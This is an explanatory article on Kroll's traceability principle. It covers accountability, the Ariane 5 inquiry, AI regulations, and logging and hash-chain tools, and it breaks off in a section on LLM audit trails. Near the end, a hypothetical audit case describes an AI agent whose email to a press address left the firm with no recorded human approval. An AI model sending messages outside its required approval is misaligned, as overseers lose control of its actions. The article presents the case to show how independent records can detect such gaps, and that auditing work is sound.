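# Joshua Kroll's principle of traceability: how records make computing systems accountable

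## What Kroll means by traceability and why accountability needs it

Traceability is the principle that the people who build and run a computing system should keep records that let others establish how it worked, how and for what purpose its makers created it, and why it behaves as it does. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, set out the principle in *Outlining Traceability* (2021), a paper for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Accountability is a widely shared goal for computer systems, and Kroll proposes to achieve it by making them traceable. He drew software requirements from AI principles and other policy documents from around the world, matched them with the available tools, and identified where the tools fall short.

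Kroll's definition requires records to connect what a system did to the human decisions behind it and to the goals of governance. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan and stores only the time, the applicant's data and the result. That log shows what the system did mechanically, but a reader should also be able to ask who set the threshold for refusal and what it was meant to achieve. Later writers have made the link to people more explicit. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to link an outcome back to design choices, uses of data and the responsible parties.

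### Accountability as a relationship

The case for keeping these records rests on a view of accountability that Kroll had published the year before in *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020). He treats accountability as a relationship in which one person or organisation must answer to another for certain outcomes and can face consequences. A demand for an "accountable algorithm" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies who must answer, to whom, and for what. Even when the records describe a machine, only a person or a body such as a company can bear responsibility for it.

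What people are held accountable for can vary a good deal, even with a single system. Kroll's example is a credit score. One critic may ask whether the score measures the risk of default correctly. Another may ask whether a lender could defend its use of the score in court, and a third whether the resulting distribution of credit is just. A statistician can help with the first question, but the third is political. Evidence that satisfies one critic may be useless to another.

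Kroll distinguishes three senses of "accountability". The simplest is accounting, which means keeping records of what a system did so that someone can review them later. The records must be faithful and stay unaltered until the review. Both facts must be evident to the overseer, who is the person or body entitled to examine the records and attach consequences to them, and to anyone who relies on the overseer's judgement. The second sense is responsibility, in which a party faces consequences for an outcome because it caused the outcome, was at fault for it, or had a duty concerning it. The most abstract sense is normative fidelity, which is how well a system's behaviour matches the social, legal and moral norms that apply to it. In a September talk, *A Path towards Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Kroll (2020) assigned each sense to a level of the system. Accounting concerns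 its components, responsibility concerns the people who own and control it, and normative fidelity concerns the setting in which it operates.

Records provide evidence at each of these levels. A log of inputs and outputs may be enough to show that a system caused some harm. Showing fault takes more evidence, because blame presupposes that somebody could have acted differently, and an overseer can judge that only by learning what the alternatives were and who chose among them. To judge normative fidelity, the overseer also needs to know what the system was for. Kroll is clear that records do not amount to accountability by themselves and do little for it if nobody acts on them.

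### Judging after the fact

Engineers usually try to ensure that a system behaves well by stating a rule in advance, turning it into requirements, building to those requirements and verifying the result. Kroll accepts this approach where it works, as when engineers establish a bridge's load limit before building it. His argument concerns rules that are very complex, disputed, or in need of interpretation. In the 2020 talk he contrasted a rule that a president must be at least 35 years old with a standard that a president must be "sufficiently mature". A program can apply the rule, but applying the standard requires a person's judgement. Much of the law that bears on computer systems also requires judgement, such as deciding whether consent was informed, whether copying was fair use, or whether a lender discriminated.

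Fairness and privacy are harder still because they are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, meaning that people share the broad idea but disagree about what would realise it. A designer who writes one definition of fairness into a program takes a side in that disagreement. Legislatures often avoid taking a side by leaving a law vague on purpose and letting regulators and courts decide particular cases, when the facts are known. Kroll argues that machine learning bypasses this process because designers tend to use it where they cannot state the rule themselves. The system extracts a rule from data, and no engineer or policymaker has scrutinised that rule beforehand.

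Review after the fact can still separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct in particular cases, without a complete definition of either. People who cannot agree on what fairness requires may be able to agree on a procedure for weighing competing claims as they arise. But such review depends on evidence of how the system operated and how its makers created it, so the makers have to design the system to produce that evidence. They should first decide what oversight the system needs, then choose records that support it. Reviewers of a government office don't examine its clerks' neurons, and for a computing system, too, a selective account at a useful level of detail is usually better than a complete causal history.

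Kroll told his audience in the 2020 talk that "Values are ideals. Accountability is achievable," but the second claim is more doubtful than the first. People who disagree about fairness can disagree just as sharply about who should judge it. In the same slides, Kroll acknowledges a drawback for builders, who may act freely but have to guess what an overseer will later accept. The chapter ends with the open research question of how to put the available tools into practice so that they demonstrably support accountability. The argument does establish the more modest claim that a society needs the evidence if it means to judge contested cases afterwards.

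### What the Ariane 5 inquiry had to find out

Kroll opens the chapter with the maiden flight of Ariane 5, a European rocket that veered off course and exploded less than a minute after launch on 4 June 1996, at a direct cost of about $370 million. Investigators reconstructed the mechanical fault almost completely. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), software in the unit that measures the rocket's position and movement tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. The number was too large, so the unit shut down. The backup unit, running identical software, had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic output from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had never occurred. The board had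 telemetry, the source code and the memory contents recovered from both units, and simulations reproduced the whole sequence.

That evidence does not explain why the code was running. The faulty conversion belonged to a routine that aligns the unit before launch and serves no purpose after liftoff. More than ten years earlier, the designers of previous Ariane models had let the routine run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that a countdown halted late could resume without realigning the unit, which took 45 minutes or more. The feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". The board could only add that this was "presumably" because engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

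Leaving out the protection against an oversized number was also deliberate. An analysis had found seven variables at risk. Engineers protected four and left three unprotected, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80% and believed that the remaining values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This reasoning failed for one of the three on Ariane 5, whose horizontal velocity builds up five times faster than Ariane 4's. The board found no justification for the decision in the source code. Partners at several contractual levels had jointly made that decision and had also agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The volume of documentation then hid the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody had intended that.

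The board's foreword praises the programme for the "completeness and traceability of documents", so the programme could evidently find its papers. But it lacked a usable connection between a line of code and the reason for it, which is much closer to what Kroll means by traceability. The board's recommendations also support this reading. It asked the programme to give justification documents the same attention as code, to bring outsiders into reviews that would weigh the substance of arguments, and to establish clear authority among the partners.

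No individual or team answered for the loss, because programmers, designers, testers and managers had each attended to their own part. Kroll thinks clearer lines of responsibility would probably have led someone to demand more testing, but this is conjecture. The board did find that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. However, the engineers had planned to include the real units in their full-system simulations and dropped the plan in 1992, for reasons the board considered technically valid even though it thought the decision risky. A single responsible manager might have accepted those reasons too. The accident is better evidence for the narrower point that a perfect record of a malfunction can leave the decisions behind it unclear.

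### Why publishing the code does not prove a fair draw

Disclosing a system's existence, workings or data to some audience does not always show how the system produced a result, although this kind of transparency is the remedy that critics of opaque software most often propose. Kroll's standard counterexample is a lottery, because few procedures are easier to understand. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that gives each participant a random number and awards the prizes to those with the lowest numbers. Anyone can read the code and see that it is fair. But the program produces different numbers on every run, so an observer cannot repeat the draw to check the result. Even if the code, the list of entrants and the computer's whole operating environment are public, an observer cannot confirm that this program produced the announced winners.

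An operator could exploit that gap by rerunning the honest program until a friend wins. In a fair draw among *n* entries, a given entry wins with probability 1/*n*, so the operator needs *n* runs on average. That would take far too long with balls in a tumbler, but a computer can do thousands or millions of runs in minutes, and the winning run looks exactly like an honest one. Insiders have rigged computerised draws in other ways. An employee of the association behind the American "Hot Lotto" game was convicted of installing software on the machine that controlled the drawing and using what it revealed to buy winning tickets.

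Kroll and his co-authors apply the point to the US diversity visa lottery, which offers permanent residence to 50,000 immigrants a year. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and winners can face reprisals at home from people who take a win as proof of secret collaboration with the United States. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management led the State Department to announce incorrect results. Disclosure could not settle such doubts, because the software drew its random numbers in a way that nobody could reproduce and applicants do not want their names published. Replacing names with record numbers would not help, because an operator could assign a winning number to a favoured person after the draw. Kroll and his co-authors propose a redesigned procedure in which the department would commit in advance to its program and its list of entrants, take part of the randomness from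 outsiders, and prove mathematically that the announced result followed from these, without revealing the entrants' data.

That would prove that the department had applied one rule to everyone. Whether the rule is a good one is a separate question, as Kroll and his coauthors say. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to their article, Kim (2017) argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. In the terms of the 2020 chapter, a verified draw provides excellent accounting, but someone must still judge its normative fidelity.

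Disclosure can also do harm. If guards at a military gate vary their procedures from day to day, an intruder could use a published schedule to choose when to come. If tax authorities reveal which entries on a return arouse suspicion, cheats can learn to avoid them. Other disclosures expose personal data or trade secrets. For these reasons, Kroll treats transparency as a means to accountability, valuable when it gives a particular audience the information it needs to hold someone to account. Giving a competent regulator a confidential file may do more for accountability than publishing source code.

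### The argument against inscrutability

Kroll (2018) argued in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, before he wrote about traceability, that people can be held to account for an AI system even if its makers cannot say why the learned model produces a given output. Some critics would say that such a system leaves nothing intelligible to record. Kroll calls this complaint a category error, because these critics look for understanding in the machinery and overlook the people who decided that it was fit for some use. Those people must have had reasons, and an overseer can demand them. The overseer can ask how they determined the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice. If they have no answers, the fault is theirs, and Kroll calls deploying such a system malpractice.

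Kroll distinguishes two ways to understand a system. Intensional understanding comes from its design: its goals, requirements and the reasons for building it one way rather than another. Extensional understanding comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and effects, which outsiders can sometimes do without the owner's help. The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether an arrested person will reoffend. It found that the tool wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Such measurement can reveal a harm but may not explain how the system causes it, and Kroll also wants design records.

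His claim that information about design decisions "is always available" goes too far. In the same article, he says that poorly documented development is "remarkably common" and that a specification may exist only in the minds of the development team. The 2020 chapter adds that engineers don't scrutinize a rule learned from data as they would a rule they wrote. Design records can show why a company trusted a model and how the company tested it, but they may not reveal what the model learned. Kroll can still claim that a model's owner has a duty to explain the decision to use it, even without knowing its inner workings.

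### Neighbouring ideas

A medical case from Kroll's chapter shows how traceability differs from explaining a single output. Researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and the models rated patients with asthma as lower risk, though doctors knew their risk was higher. The hospital had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where better treatment improved their survival, and the training data reflected this. Someone explaining one patient's score could have said accurately that asthma had lowered it, but would have needed to know how the data had come about to discover the mistake.

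Provenance, the recorded origin and history of data, a model or an output, would help there. The computer scientists and lawyers Singh, Cobbe and Norval use the term decision provenance for a broader record, which *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises as covering a decision's inputs, nature and later effects. Traceability in Kroll's sense includes such histories and adds the purposes and choices behind them. Work on provenance has been moving towards recording these too. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that a model's history include the safety thresholds and release criteria that decided which version reached the public.

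The word "traceability" is also used in commerce, where it means following goods from origin to buyer. Thylstrup, Archer and Ravn (2022), in *Traceability*, describe tea growers who plant food crops too close to a river, in breach of a sustainability standard. Auditors with paper forms could overlook a minor violation. Digital records leave almost no room for that, and smallholders risk losing their certification. Kroll wants records to support case-by-case judgement, but here better records have reduced the scope for it.

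Kroll's principle is closely related to requirements traceability, and easily confused with it. Requirements traceability is the older engineering practice of linking each requirement to the design, code and tests that fulfil it. *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2019) notes that engineers traditionally managed these links, often internally, to make software easier to maintain, whereas AI policy uses the word in connection with responsibility for decisions. The difference matters because a link can be correct even when the reason for the requirement is obsolete. On Ariane 5, an engineer who traced the alignment routine back to its source would have found a genuine requirement, written for an earlier rocket.

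Some engineering definitions of traceability include reasons. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes one under which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing", but notes that the traced record alone cannot show whether a reason was good enough. Kroll leaves that judgment to the overseer, who must compare the records with a view of what the system should have done.

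## What AI principles and laws require to be traceable

The first step in *Outlining Traceability* is to turn policy documents into software requirements. This is difficult because officials can agree on a sentence even if they each read it differently, but a programmer has to know which values to store and for how long.

### Four versions of the principle

The wording of traceability requirements varied across four documents from the two years before Kroll's paper. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. They call for traceability "in relation to datasets, processes and decisions made during the AI system lifecycle", so that people can analyse what a system produced and respond to inquiries. The clause applies to everyone with an active part in building or running a system, but only as far as is appropriate to the context and consistent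 with the state of the art. The OECD did not specify whose inquiries should be answered. In 2024 it moved the clause from the principle on robustness, security and safety to the one on accountability, which brings the text closer to Kroll's use of the idea.

A month before the OECD acted, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines that placed traceability under transparency. The group was more specific than the OECD about what to record. According to the passage reproduced in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, an online ethics guide, developers should document how they trained a system, including which input data they gathered and selected, and how. They should also document the cases or data they used to test it, the decisions it made, and the decisions it would have reached if the cases had been different, such as those of another group of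 users. An ordinary log cannot supply these other decisions, because the system never made them. The guidelines call for documentation "to the best possible standard", but they have never been binding.

The US Defense Department adopted "traceable" as one of five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under this principle, "relevant personnel" should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how the department develops it and how it operates, supported by auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The audience is therefore the department's own staff. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also US guidance, has a similar but broader requirement that covers development and testing, operation, users' behaviour and auditing. It also recommends that developers support forensic analysis when a criminal investigation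 requires it. But it warns that an adversary who can query the audit trail may learn how the algorithm works and attack it, which gives military developers a reason to limit who has access.

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, set principles for civilian uses of AI by federal agencies. Under the heading "responsible and traceable", agencies "shall" ensure that people's roles and responsibilities are clearly defined and assigned. The wording on records is weaker. The design, development, acquisition and use of AI, and the relevant inputs and outputs of particular applications, "should" be well documented and traceable, "as appropriate and to the extent practicable". An agency with poor records could argue that better ones were impracticable, and the clause has no test for judging that argument.

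All four texts cover data and development, and the OECD's "decisions" and the order's "responsibilities" come close to Kroll's concern with the people behind a system. But none of the four clauses identifies an overseer, so in Kroll's terms they describe the accounting without the relationship to whoever receives it.

Some later guidance covers what people do with the records. *From Principles to Practice* (2024), a review of AI ethics and regulation, describes a framework from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, that advises organisations to document the results of their monitoring and any corrective action they took. Such a record would show whether anyone responded to a known fault. The review also cites Kroll for the view that traceability "guarantees" that AI systems are monitored, held accountable and made to conform to norms. Kroll's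 own position is weaker, since he holds that records do little for accountability if nobody acts on them.

### Turning a clause into requirements

The European expert group's list is the most detailed of the four, so it is a fair test of how far a principle can guide an engineer. Kroll divides the evidence a system should produce into three stages: specifications, requirements and tests during development; inputs, outputs and decisions during operation; and performance measures and monitoring after deployment. An engineer for a city council that uses a learned model to rank applicants for social housing might turn the group's list into requirements like these, each with a check that an outsider could carry out.

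| Subject of the clause | A possible requirement | A possible test | What the clause leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of training data | Store the source and selection rule of each training set, with the name of the person who approved it | Give an outsider one version of the model; the outsider must find its training set and the approver within a day | Whether the approver must also give reasons |
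| Testing and validation | Fix the pass mark before testing and store it with the test data and results | Check that the pass mark has an earlier date than the first result | What rate of error is acceptable, and who may decide |
| Decisions made | Store each applicant's data as the model received them, the model's version, its score and the official's final decision | Rerun 200 past cases, chosen at random; every score must match | How long to keep the records, and who may see them |
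| Decisions in different cases | Each month, rerun all cases with the applicant's sex changed, and store the differences | An outsider must be able to reproduce the monthly figures | Which groups to compare, and whether changing one trait produces a realistic applicant |

The clause contains none of the numbers in the table. Another engineer could choose 20 cases and a month, and just as fairly claim to have followed the guidelines. The last row involves a more basic choice about what counts as unfair. In most cities, male and female applicants also differ in income, household size and work history, so changing only the recorded sex tests a narrower idea of unfairness than comparing the real outcomes of men and women. An engineer who picks one of these tests takes a side in the kind of dispute that Kroll wants to leave to an overseer.

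Kroll might welcome some of this vagueness. His 2020 slides describe respect for values and norms as "possibly counterproductive to specify" and recommend managing it through oversight and review. This advice is sound for fairness but much weaker for records, because an overseer can decide what counts as fair after the event but cannot recover an input that nobody stored. Someone has to decide beforehand what to keep and for how long. If a principle does not specify this, the organisation under review in effect decides.

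A narrower definition is easier to test. *From Traceability to Justifiability* quotes a security control from NIST, the US standards agency, which calls for the ability to trace security-relevant actions to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". An auditor can pick a deleted file and check whose account was behind the deletion. The control is this precise because it covers only one of the links that Kroll asks for, the one between an action and a person or program. The auditor would still have to ask whether the deletion was justified.

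### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a regulation from 2024, settles several of these questions for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, rather than on the deployer, the company or public body that uses it.

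Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, sets out the provider's current duties. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies with the Act and give national authorities and accredited assessors the information they need to check this. The minimum contents, listed in Annex IV, include the key design choices, with "the rationale and assumptions made", and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The Ariane 5 inquiry board looked for such a rationale in the source code and found none.

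Article 10 of the Act also requires a provider's data practices to address where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned them, and what the provider assumes they measure. The last requirement is relevant to the pneumonia models, whose training data reflected the hospital's treatment of asthmatic patients as well as the danger of the disease. A provider could still write down a mistaken assumption, but a doctor reviewing the file could then challenge it.

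Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, to a degree of traceability that suits its purpose. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to monitoring the product after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. For most systems, the article leaves the choice of events to the provider. But if a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, its logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The logs need not include input data from searches without a match, so someone investigating why a system missed a wanted person may find little to examine.

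The retention periods differ widely. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation and quality management records available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Member states must arrange for these documents to remain available if the provider goes bankrupt. Article 19 requires the provider to keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control.

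Someone who learns a year later that software wrongly rejected their job application could therefore find that the company still has its design documents but no longer has the record of the decision. The minimum is short because logs often contain personal data, which European privacy law discourages keeping longer than necessary. A provider must also choose a period that suits the system's purpose, which for hiring software could well be longer than six months. But the provider makes that judgement first, and an authority that disagrees may find out only after the logs have been deleted.

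Unlike the principles, the Act makes companies answer to authorities with legal powers. A provider must demonstrate that its system conforms when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Its quality management system must also include "an accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Even a provider that considers its Annex III system not to be high-risk must document that assessment before the system goes on sale, and hand it over if an authority asks. These provisions specify who is in the accountability relationship Kroll describes, a company and a public authority, but they don't give the rejected applicant direct access to the documentation.

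### Dates, exceptions and inherited systems

As of December 2026, none of these duties on high-risk systems applies. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the legislation, the amendment entered into force on 27 July. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The amendment did not change the wording of the articles on logging and retention.

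Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 could remain on sale for years without the logs that Article 12 describes. The rule spares companies from rebuilding existing products, but it also gives them a reason to leave old designs unchanged.

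The amendment also reduces some paperwork. Small and medium-sized firms could already provide the technical documentation in a simplified form, and the amendment extends this option to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. The European Commission has not yet produced the form, so nobody can judge how much of the design rationale it will preserve. AI in machinery will come under separate machinery rules, which the Commission must write to reflect the Act's requirements. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit particular duties, including those on documentation and logs, where the product's own legislation protects people equally well.

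Another change concerns systems that pass from one company to another. Suppose a firm buys a general text-analysis tool and turns it into software for screening job applicants. The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but the original developer knows how the tool was made. European Union law now requires that developer to give the new provider the documentation it needs to meet its own duties, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But the obligation disappears if the developer has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of sale can therefore leave an investigator without the records they would most need. The new provider would still have to document its own product, and might be unable to.

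### A principle without a required document

The US Defense Department has had a traceability principle since 2020, so its rules for buying software can show how far such a principle affects practice. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main procedure for acquiring custom software. They gathered the policies that governed the pathway in November 2025 and drew on the department's ethical principles and its 2022 strategy for responsible AI. They then took an imaginary programme through the planning phase and checked at each point whether the policies specified what staff should record, who was responsible and what would trigger a decision.

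The imaginary programme was a targeting system that combines optical images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. It had to run on local hardware in places with poor communications. For comparison, Lugo and Davis took a conventional program for planning fuel-efficient flights through the same steps, which helps to separate problems specific to AI from general vagueness in the rules. They rated the policies' guidance "explicit" where it gave direct, usable instructions, "partial" where it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" where it offered nothing meaningful.

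For the targeting system, testing was rated explicit, while data governance, lifecycle management, human oversight, and the combined category of cybersecurity and traceability were rated partial. Within that combined category, the department's rules were stronger on cybersecurity than on traceability. No policy clearly required a record for each release that linked the versions of the data, the training configuration, the model's weights (the numerical values it learned), the other software it depended on, and the configuration in use. If the system recommended a wrong target, investigators might be unable to tell whether the cause was a flaw in the code, corrupted training data, a compromised model, or a component from an untrusted supplier. The flight planner did not have this problem, because ordinary version control can link a release of conventional software to its source.

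The ratings are the judgements of one person, whichever of Lugo and Davis had experience of defence procurement. That experience probably improved the reading of the rules, but nobody else coded the policies independently, so it is harder to know whether another expert would agree. The study also covered only planning documents for an invented programme, so it could not detect whether a real office might keep all the missing links because its engineers think them necessary. Its evidence concerns what the rules guarantee, and it is persuasive on that question because the ratings rest on identifiable gaps in named policies.

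Human oversight had a similar weakness. The department had published extensive guidance on accountability and the limits of acceptable use, but the pathway had no dedicated document or review in which a programme had to show, before development began, that it had followed this guidance. Lugo and Davis recommend adding a sub-path for AI programmes to the existing pathway and making the missing records mandatory. Their proposed chain would let investigators establish which data had trained a failed model, but it does not record who chose those data or why that person thought them suitable for selecting targets.

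## Which records and tools make a system traceable

Tracing a model's output back to the people responsible for it takes several kinds of record, which different people make with different tools. *Outlining Traceability* maps the tools available in 2021. Kroll's 2020 chapter includes technical tools, such as cryptography and software verification, which means proving that a program does what its specification says. It also includes rules for organisations, under which they write down the requirements, test the product against them, have reviewers look for faults, and let nobody change the code alone.

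### Choosing what to record

Kroll starts from the oversight a system needs, then works out which records that oversight requires. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) presents a more detailed method with a similar starting point. The method comes from English administrative law, under which a court usually examines how an official reached a decision rather than whether the decision was right. An official must, for example, consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can apply that rule to a learned model without understanding its mathematics, by checking which factors the designer selected, which data the model was trained on, and what information the model received about the person concerned.

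For each stage of a system's life, Cobbe and colleagues ask who will have to account to whom. They then ask whether the information is relevant to that relationship, accurate (which for them includes complete and representative), proportionate to the scrutiny needed, and comprehensible to those who receive it. A regulator looking for discrimination by a lender might need the results of 50,000 applications, broken down by sex and age. A rejected applicant is more likely to want the few facts that decided their own case.

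Recording everything would fail these tests because it takes a lot of storage, exposes personal data to misuse, and can leave reviewers with more material than they can search. Organisations also record too little, often because staff don't realise that a discussion about the system's purpose will matter later. Incomplete records can mislead reviewers, because the fault may appear to lie in whichever part of the process someone happened to document.

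The tests can also conflict, since a proportionate record may omit what an unexpected inquiry needs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a study of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), recommends keeping a common record of actions and giving each audience only the part it needs. This protects people when an organisation discloses records, but it helps less when the organisation collects them, because someone still has to decide how much the common record should hold.

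### The records at each stage

Cobbe and colleagues follow a system from its commissioning to the investigation of its effects. Most of the records they suggest are ordinary business documents or the by-products of engineering tools.

| Stage | Main records | Who makes them | Typical tools | What an overseer can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and requirements | Aim, scope and justification; impact assessment; supplier contracts | Managers who commission the system | Requirements documents, minutes, assessment forms | What was the system for, and who decided it was needed? |
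| Design | Links between requirements, design, code and tests; rejected options | Engineers | Requirements databases, version control | Why does this part of the system exist? |
| Data and training | Origin and cleaning of the data; versions of data and code; training settings | Data collectors and model developers | Datasheets, experiment trackers | Which data produced this model, and who chose them? |
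| Testing and release | Test data, results and known limits; approval and its conditions | Developers and the approving manager | Model cards, signed approvals | What did the approver know? |
| Operation | Inputs, outputs, model version and settings; the final human decision | Software and its users | Automatic logs | What happened in this case? |
| Later changes | The change, its reason, new tests and approval; incidents | Operators and managers | Change-control software, incident reports | Did a change cause the problem, and who allowed it? |

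A system bought from a supplier may be untraceable from the start. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian applicant who was refused information about how a government system had calculated rental subsidies, because a company owned the system and its workings were protected intellectual property. They recommend that buyers make sure they can audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. Buyers have the most power to demand these rights before they sign the contract.

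At the design stage, NASA requires links in both directions. Engineers can follow them down from a requirement to find anything that nobody has built or tested, or up from the code to find functions that no requirement justifies. *From Traceability to Justifiability* notes that, in practice, organisations approximate such links with ticket keys, build numbers and consistent identifiers. These are useful only if someone maintains them, and *Understanding the Challenges of Deploying Live-Traceability Solutions* (2023) reports that many projects have incomplete and inaccurate links because the work is slow and prone to error. Language-processing software can suggest missing links by finding documents with similar content, but an engineer still needs to confirm them because similar wording is weak evidence that one document was the reason for another.

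The best-known record for data is the datasheet, a list of questions about why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what uses suit it. Data collectors often work for a different organisation from the model's developers and may be unable to answer the later questions. The developers should also record their own choices. For example, a university's developers might use school grades to measure success when predicting which applicants will succeed, which replaces a broad idea with a convenient number. An overseer should be able to find out who made that choice and why.

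A model card similarly describes a trained model's intended use, test results (including results for different groups of people) and limitations. The measures used in those tests need as much explanation as the results. ProPublica judged COMPAS unfair because of its unequal error rates, but the tool's developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. As Cobbe and colleagues point out, the tool could not satisfy both definitions of fairness at once. A file that records only that a model "passed its fairness test" therefore omits the choice of definition, which an overseer would most want to examine.

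An investigator may want to reproduce a particular result from a running system. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, calls for inputs and outputs to be stored. If chance affects the result, the catalogue also calls on developers to store any of the model's intermediate calculations needed to reproduce it, or to examine whether storing the random seed, the number that starts a sequence of random choices, is enough. Cobbe and colleagues add that the records must describe what actually happens. For example, a bank's manual may require an officer to review every refusal, while the log shows that officers confirm most refusals within five seconds.

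### What makes a record trustworthy

Engineers have much better tools for detecting a later change to a record than for checking that it was faithful when someone made it. Most of the tools for detecting changes use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data and that in practice changes whenever the data change. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

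*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *e*ₙ is entry number *n*, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint, and *H* is the function that computes it.

Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and an employee alters entry 400. The entry's stored fingerprint no longer matches its contents, so anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. But an employee who controls the whole log can also recompute the fingerprints of entries 400 to 1,000 in a fraction of a second, and the forged chain will pass the check. Others can detect the forgery only if someone outside the organisation already holds the original fingerprint of entry 1,000, which will differ from the forged one. That copy would also reveal the change if the employee deleted the last 50 entries, even though the shorter chain is still valid.

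*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes an arrangement of this kind, in which an organisation keeps its own signed log and periodically deposits a fingerprint of it with an outside service, without needing a public blockchain. A digital signature adds evidence of who made an entry, since only the holder of a secret key can produce it. However, signatures can expose employees to pressure or invade their privacy, so the proposal allows them to sign under pseudonyms or have a steward sign instead.

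Much of this technology is older than Kroll's paper. *AUDITA* (2026) traces it to systems such as PeerReview, in which computers sign all their messages and witnesses check the logs. PeerReview could link a detected fault to a particular machine, and a machine that had behaved correctly could always disprove a false accusation. This protection gives honest operators a good reason to want reliable records too.

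Several standards now support such records, and some are newer than Kroll's map. *AIREP* (2026) lists two that already existed in 2021: W3C PROV, a common vocabulary for describing which people, activities and materials produced something, and in-toto, which provides verifiable records of the steps in building software. A more recent standard, RFC 9943, describes how an organisation can register signed statements with a transparency service and receive receipts that others can check. A draft internet standard covers hash-chained records of AI agents' actions, and AUDITA describes it as mapped to the logging article of the EU's AI Act. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that engineers are still working to make tamper-evident logs fast enough.

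None of these tools corrects an entry that was false when it was written. If a bank's software applies a threshold of 7% but logs 8%, a hash chain will preserve the wrong number. A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends comparing the log with a record that the system under review does not write.

Zhao illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log contains an on-screen confirmation for a message to a press address. Records from the mail gateway, a separate system, show that the message left the firm, but the log of the server that issues permissions contains no approval for it. If that log is complete, this one message disproves the claim under the firm's stated policy. For another email, the agent's log lists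 no permission and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so an auditor cannot determine whether anyone approved it. Even complete records would not show what the approver understood.

Overseers can check the faithfulness of records more rigorously for calculations than for managers' stated reasons. For a calculation, an overseer can rerun a sample of cases, or the operator can supply a mathematical proof that a particular program produced the result, as in the redesigned visa lottery. A manager's stated reason can't be proved in a comparable way. An overseer can compare it with emails and test reports from the time, or question the manager, but has to judge whether it is honest.

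### An audit trail for large language models

In January 2026, three computer scientists at Brown University published the most complete of these recent designs, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots and many writing tools. The researchers argue that model cards describe a system at only one moment, while the software that tracks training often omits who approved a change and why. Their design records technical changes, who approved them, and why in a single chronological log.

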